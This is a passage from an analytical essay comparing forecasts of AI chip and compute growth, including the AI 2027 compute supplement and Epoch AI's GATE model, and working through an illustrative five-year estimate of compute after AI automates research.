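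Their estimate doesn't account for choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added this, using their finding that efficiency with compute has recently doubled every 4.6 points, or about 15% per point. In a fully automated lab, the loop would then sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments made up more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that results from one chip apply to frontier research.

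OpenAI is well short of full automation, since people there still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But it could already directly estimate the elasticity that these studies have to infer. It could give similar teams the same agents and different amounts of compute, then vary the agents while holding compute fixed, and compare the teams' progress.

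## Forecasts of compute growth, and a worked estimate

If software research runs short of compute, its pace depends partly on how fast the chip supply grows. Published forecasts of that supply differ mainly in what they assume about wafers, investment and AI's effect on chip research. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The rate comes from multiplying growth in chip efficiency by growth in quantity:

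1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23.

Efficiency here means performance per area of silicon. For example, Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100 on about 2.4 times as much silicon. That would make it 2.5 times as efficient after three years, a 1.35-fold improvement each year. Quantity is the total area of silicon, so a larger chip counts as more production. This makes area a better unit than the number of chips when wafers are scarce.

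Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production. Suppliers had expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned for about 1.6-fold growth a year. Dean thought they would beat these plans and double capacity every year, but divided this yearly growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Wafers seemed very unlikely to run short before the end of 2027, since AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023. Dean expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

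In this forecast, automated chip research raises the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 by only 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100. Dean assumed that improvements would keep getting harder to find and that AI companies would use most of their automated researchers for other work.

The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later estimates. Its 2026 compute figures assume that full-year sales follow the recent trend of 2.5-fold growth.

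| Measure | Forecast of April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute added in 2024 | 5 million H100e | 5 million |
| Compute added in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
| Total at end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold |
| Compute added in 2026 | 25 million | about 32 million |
| Total at end of 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million sold |
| AI data-centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | annual rate of about $1 trillion late in the year |

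Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for 2025 was close, but the forecast for 2026 looks too low. Whether the 2025 figure was too high or too low depends on whether chips that were sold but not running count as available. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025.

Dean was less accurate about what would be scarce. Wafers became a main constraint in early 2026, almost two years earlier than Dean expected, although AI chip designers could still outbid phone makers for them.

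The leading AI company's compute was forecast to grow 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. A dollar buys more compute each year, so compute at both companies is probably growing faster than forecast.

Epoch AI's short-term forecast was slightly too high. In May 2026, it expected global compute to grow about threefold that year, as it had in 2025. By November, it had measured 2.6-fold growth over the previous 12 months.

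### Older limits and newer models

Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030 concluded that a single training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Chip supply is on course for this. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a tenth of the chips sold by the end of 2029, running at 40% of their top speed, could finish such a run in less than six weeks.

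*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, calculates how much a society should invest in AI. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. More compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more compute.

Potlogea and Ho reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that the model's default run put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Actual spending was still only about $1 trillion a year in late 2026. Potlogea and Ho also thought the model's figure of 23% economic growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes such results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

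GATE's treatment of rapid expansion is also testable. Let *x* be the rate at which companies add compute, as a fraction of the existing stock per year. The model multiplies the normal price of the added chips by

((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1) / (χ*ax*),

where *a* is 2 years and χ is 4 by default. When *x* is 1, the multiplier is (3⁴ − 1)/8 = 10. Without retirements, that rate would make the stock grow 2.7-fold a year, about as fast as it has been growing. But buyers have not paid ten times the normal price. Price-performance kept improving while the stock tripled in 2025. The default cost curve is therefore too steep for recent growth, although costs could rise more sharply once AI has taken most of the wafers that other products now use.

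The model's assumptions about chip research are more cautious than most. If *I* is spending on hardware research, the growth rate of compute per dollar is initially proportional to

*I*^0.14.

Ten times the spending would therefore speed up progress only 1.4-fold, and doubling the pace would take about 140 times the spending. The exponent is low because it combines two effects. Researchers get in each other's way, which gives an exponent of 0.4, and Epoch AI then multiplies this by 0.35 to allow for rising prices. If AI kept research labour cheap, the price effect would largely disappear. With an exponent of 0.4, ten times the research would speed up progress 2.5-fold, and doubling the pace would take about six times the research. This estimate is rough, since Epoch AI based the 0.4 loosely on work on Stockfish, a chess program.

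*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two broader views. In the first, represented by AI 2027, better software leads to an intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months, and hardware takes over later. In the second, represented by GATE, chips and robots drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence stronger for the chip feedback loop than for the software loop.

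But it understates the returns to chip research, because it treats the historical five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment as a fivefold increase rather than a 32-fold one.

### An illustrative estimate for five years

None of these forecasts combines a large speed-up in chip research with realistic limits on production. The calculation below does, but it is meant to show how the assumptions interact and is not a forecast. It covers the five years after AI takes over research and measures everything relative to the year before AI takes over.

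Let silicon output grow by a factor of *q* a year. Chip efficiency normally grows 1.35-fold a year. Automated research makes it improve *m* times as fast on a logarithmic scale, but only after a delay of *d* years. Yearly output of new compute then rises over five years by a factor of

*q*⁵ × 1.35^(*d* + *m*(5 − *d*)).

At the AI 2027 rates, *q* is 1.65, *m* is 1, and output rises about 55-fold:

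(1.65 × 1.35)⁵ = 2.2275⁵ = 55.

If a shortage of machines holds *q* to 1.3, output rises only about 17-fold:

(1.3 × 1.35)⁵ = 1.755⁵ = 17.

If AI also doubles the logarithmic rate of chip improvement, 1.35 becomes 1.35² = 1.82. With no delay, output rises about 75-fold:

(1.3 × 1.82)⁵ = 2.37⁵ = 75.

On these assumptions, doubling the pace of chip improvement more than makes up for the slower growth in production.

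The factor of 1.3 is based on the supply of EUV machines. ASML's plans would increase the number of machines by roughly 22–26% a year until 2030. If the average machine also gets 5% faster each year, total capacity grows by a factor of 1.28 (1.22 × 1.05) to 1.32 (1.26 × 1.05) a year. Dean's figure for the years after 2027, based on wafer supply, is close to this at 1.25.

This rate assumes that AI's share of EUV machines stays constant. In 2026, AI used at most 30% of them. If that share rose to 100% over five years, AI's silicon supply would grow by an additional factor of 1.27 a year. The combined growth would be 1.3 × 1.27 = 1.65 a year, so AI 2027's rate could continue for five years, but only if AI ended up with every EUV machine in the world. The rate of 1.3 makes more sense if automation comes after AI has taken most of the capacity it can get.

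Cost is another reason to doubt the faster rate. If spending rises in proportion to silicon area, growth of 1.65-fold a year would raise spending from $1 trillion a year to $12 trillion in five years. At 1.3-fold a year, it would reach $3.7 trillion.

Doubling the pace of chip improvement is ambitious but consistent with the historical returns to research. If compute per dollar doubles three to five times for each doubling of cumulative research, sustaining the faster pace for five years would take about two and a half times as much research as the industry would normally do. A tenfold increase in labour could plausibly produce that much research, even if physical trials take as long as before.

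### Adding the delays

If better designs take a year to ship, chips improve at the old rate in the first year and at the faster rate in the next four:

1.3⁵ × 1.35 × 1.82⁴ = 55.

Output in year five then returns to the figure for the AI 2027 rates. Each year of delay divides it by 1.35, so a two-year delay lowers it to 41, which is still well above the 17-fold rise without faster research.

Production could speed up later. Given how long new fabs take, year four is about the earliest they could make a large difference. Suppose silicon output grows 1.3-fold a year for three years and then doubles in each of the next two. With a one-year delay for better chips, yearly output of new compute rises

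1.3³ × 2² × 1.35 × 1.82⁴ = 131-fold.

For the first three years, this path is identical to the one without a production boom. It is the most optimistic path, because the supply of EUV machines would also have to double every year unless chipmakers found a way to do without them.

### From yearly output to installed stock

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's output makes up about 60% of the stock. If nothing retires, the stock after five years is therefore

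1 + 0.6 × (total output over the five years)

times its starting size, with output in the year before automation set to 1. When *q* is 1.3 and chip research doesn't speed up, yearly output is 1.8, 3.1, 5.4, 9.5 and 16.6. These add up to 36.4, so the stock grows 23-fold. It grows more than yearly output because the starting stock is small compared with recent sales.

A gain in software multiplies the whole stock. The table's high case is a gain of 3-fold a year, or 243-fold over five years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, which range from 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. The low case is 1.5-fold a year, or 7.6-fold over five years, and leaves out gains that depended on growing compute.

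| Path | Yearly output after five years | Installed stock | Effective compute, software gains 1.5-fold a year | Effective compute, software gains 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 rates | 55 times | 60 times | 450 times | 14,500 times |
| Machines limit quantity | 17 times | 23 times | 170 times | 5,500 times |
| The same, chips improve twice as fast | 75 times | 77 times | 590 times | 18,800 times |
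| The same, after a one-year delay | 55 times | 58 times | 440 times | 14,000 times |
| The same, after a two-year delay | 41 times | 43 times | 330 times | 10,500 times |
| One-year delay, production doubles yearly from year four | 131 times | 111 times | 840 times | 26,900 times |

Retirements and installation delays would lower these figures. GATE assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, based on failures in a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, the stock would grow 17-fold instead of 23-fold in the second row, and 64-fold instead of 77-fold in the third. The 30% rate is probably too pessimistic, because cloud companies still rent out four-year-old chips at good prices. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retirements from its totals and expects their effect to be small while sales are growing quickly. If new chips take six months to install, the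 stock in use would be another quarter to a third smaller than the stock sold.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The first row shows the effect on effective compute, and the other rows show the effect on yearly output of new compute.

| Assumption | Change | Effect after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Software gain | 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year | 32 times higher |
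| Pace of chip improvement, after a one-year delay | Normal to twice as fast | 3.3 times higher |
| Growth in silicon output | 1.3-fold to 1.65-fold a year | 3.3 times higher |
| Growth in silicon output in years four and five only | 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year | 2.4 times higher |
| Delay before better chips ship | One year to two years | 1.35 times lower |

Software matters most by a wide margin. The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because both software rates predate automation. According to 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson estimated in March 2025 that AI would most likely compress three years of progress into one. If that happened to software in the first year and progress then returned to 3-fold a year, the last column would be nine times as high.

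The software gain could also be lower if software research runs short of compute or data, a risk that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises. A path with little new hardware may therefore have a lower software gain, so the difference between the hardware paths could be larger than it looks.

Among the hardware assumptions, the pace of chip improvement has the widest plausible range. If chips improved four times as fast as normal after a one-year delay, yearly output would rise about 610-fold, and the chips themselves would be 164 times as efficient after five years. An equal gain in energy efficiency would come close to the 200-fold limit estimated for the current kind of chip, so keeping up that pace for that long looks unlikely without a new kind of device.

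The hardware paths differ much less over the first two years, when the installed stock grows 3.9-fold to 5.8-fold on every path in the table. Software multiplies effective compute by another 2.3 in the low case and 9 in the high case. If AI compressed three years of software progress into the first year, the software gain over the two years would be 81-fold.
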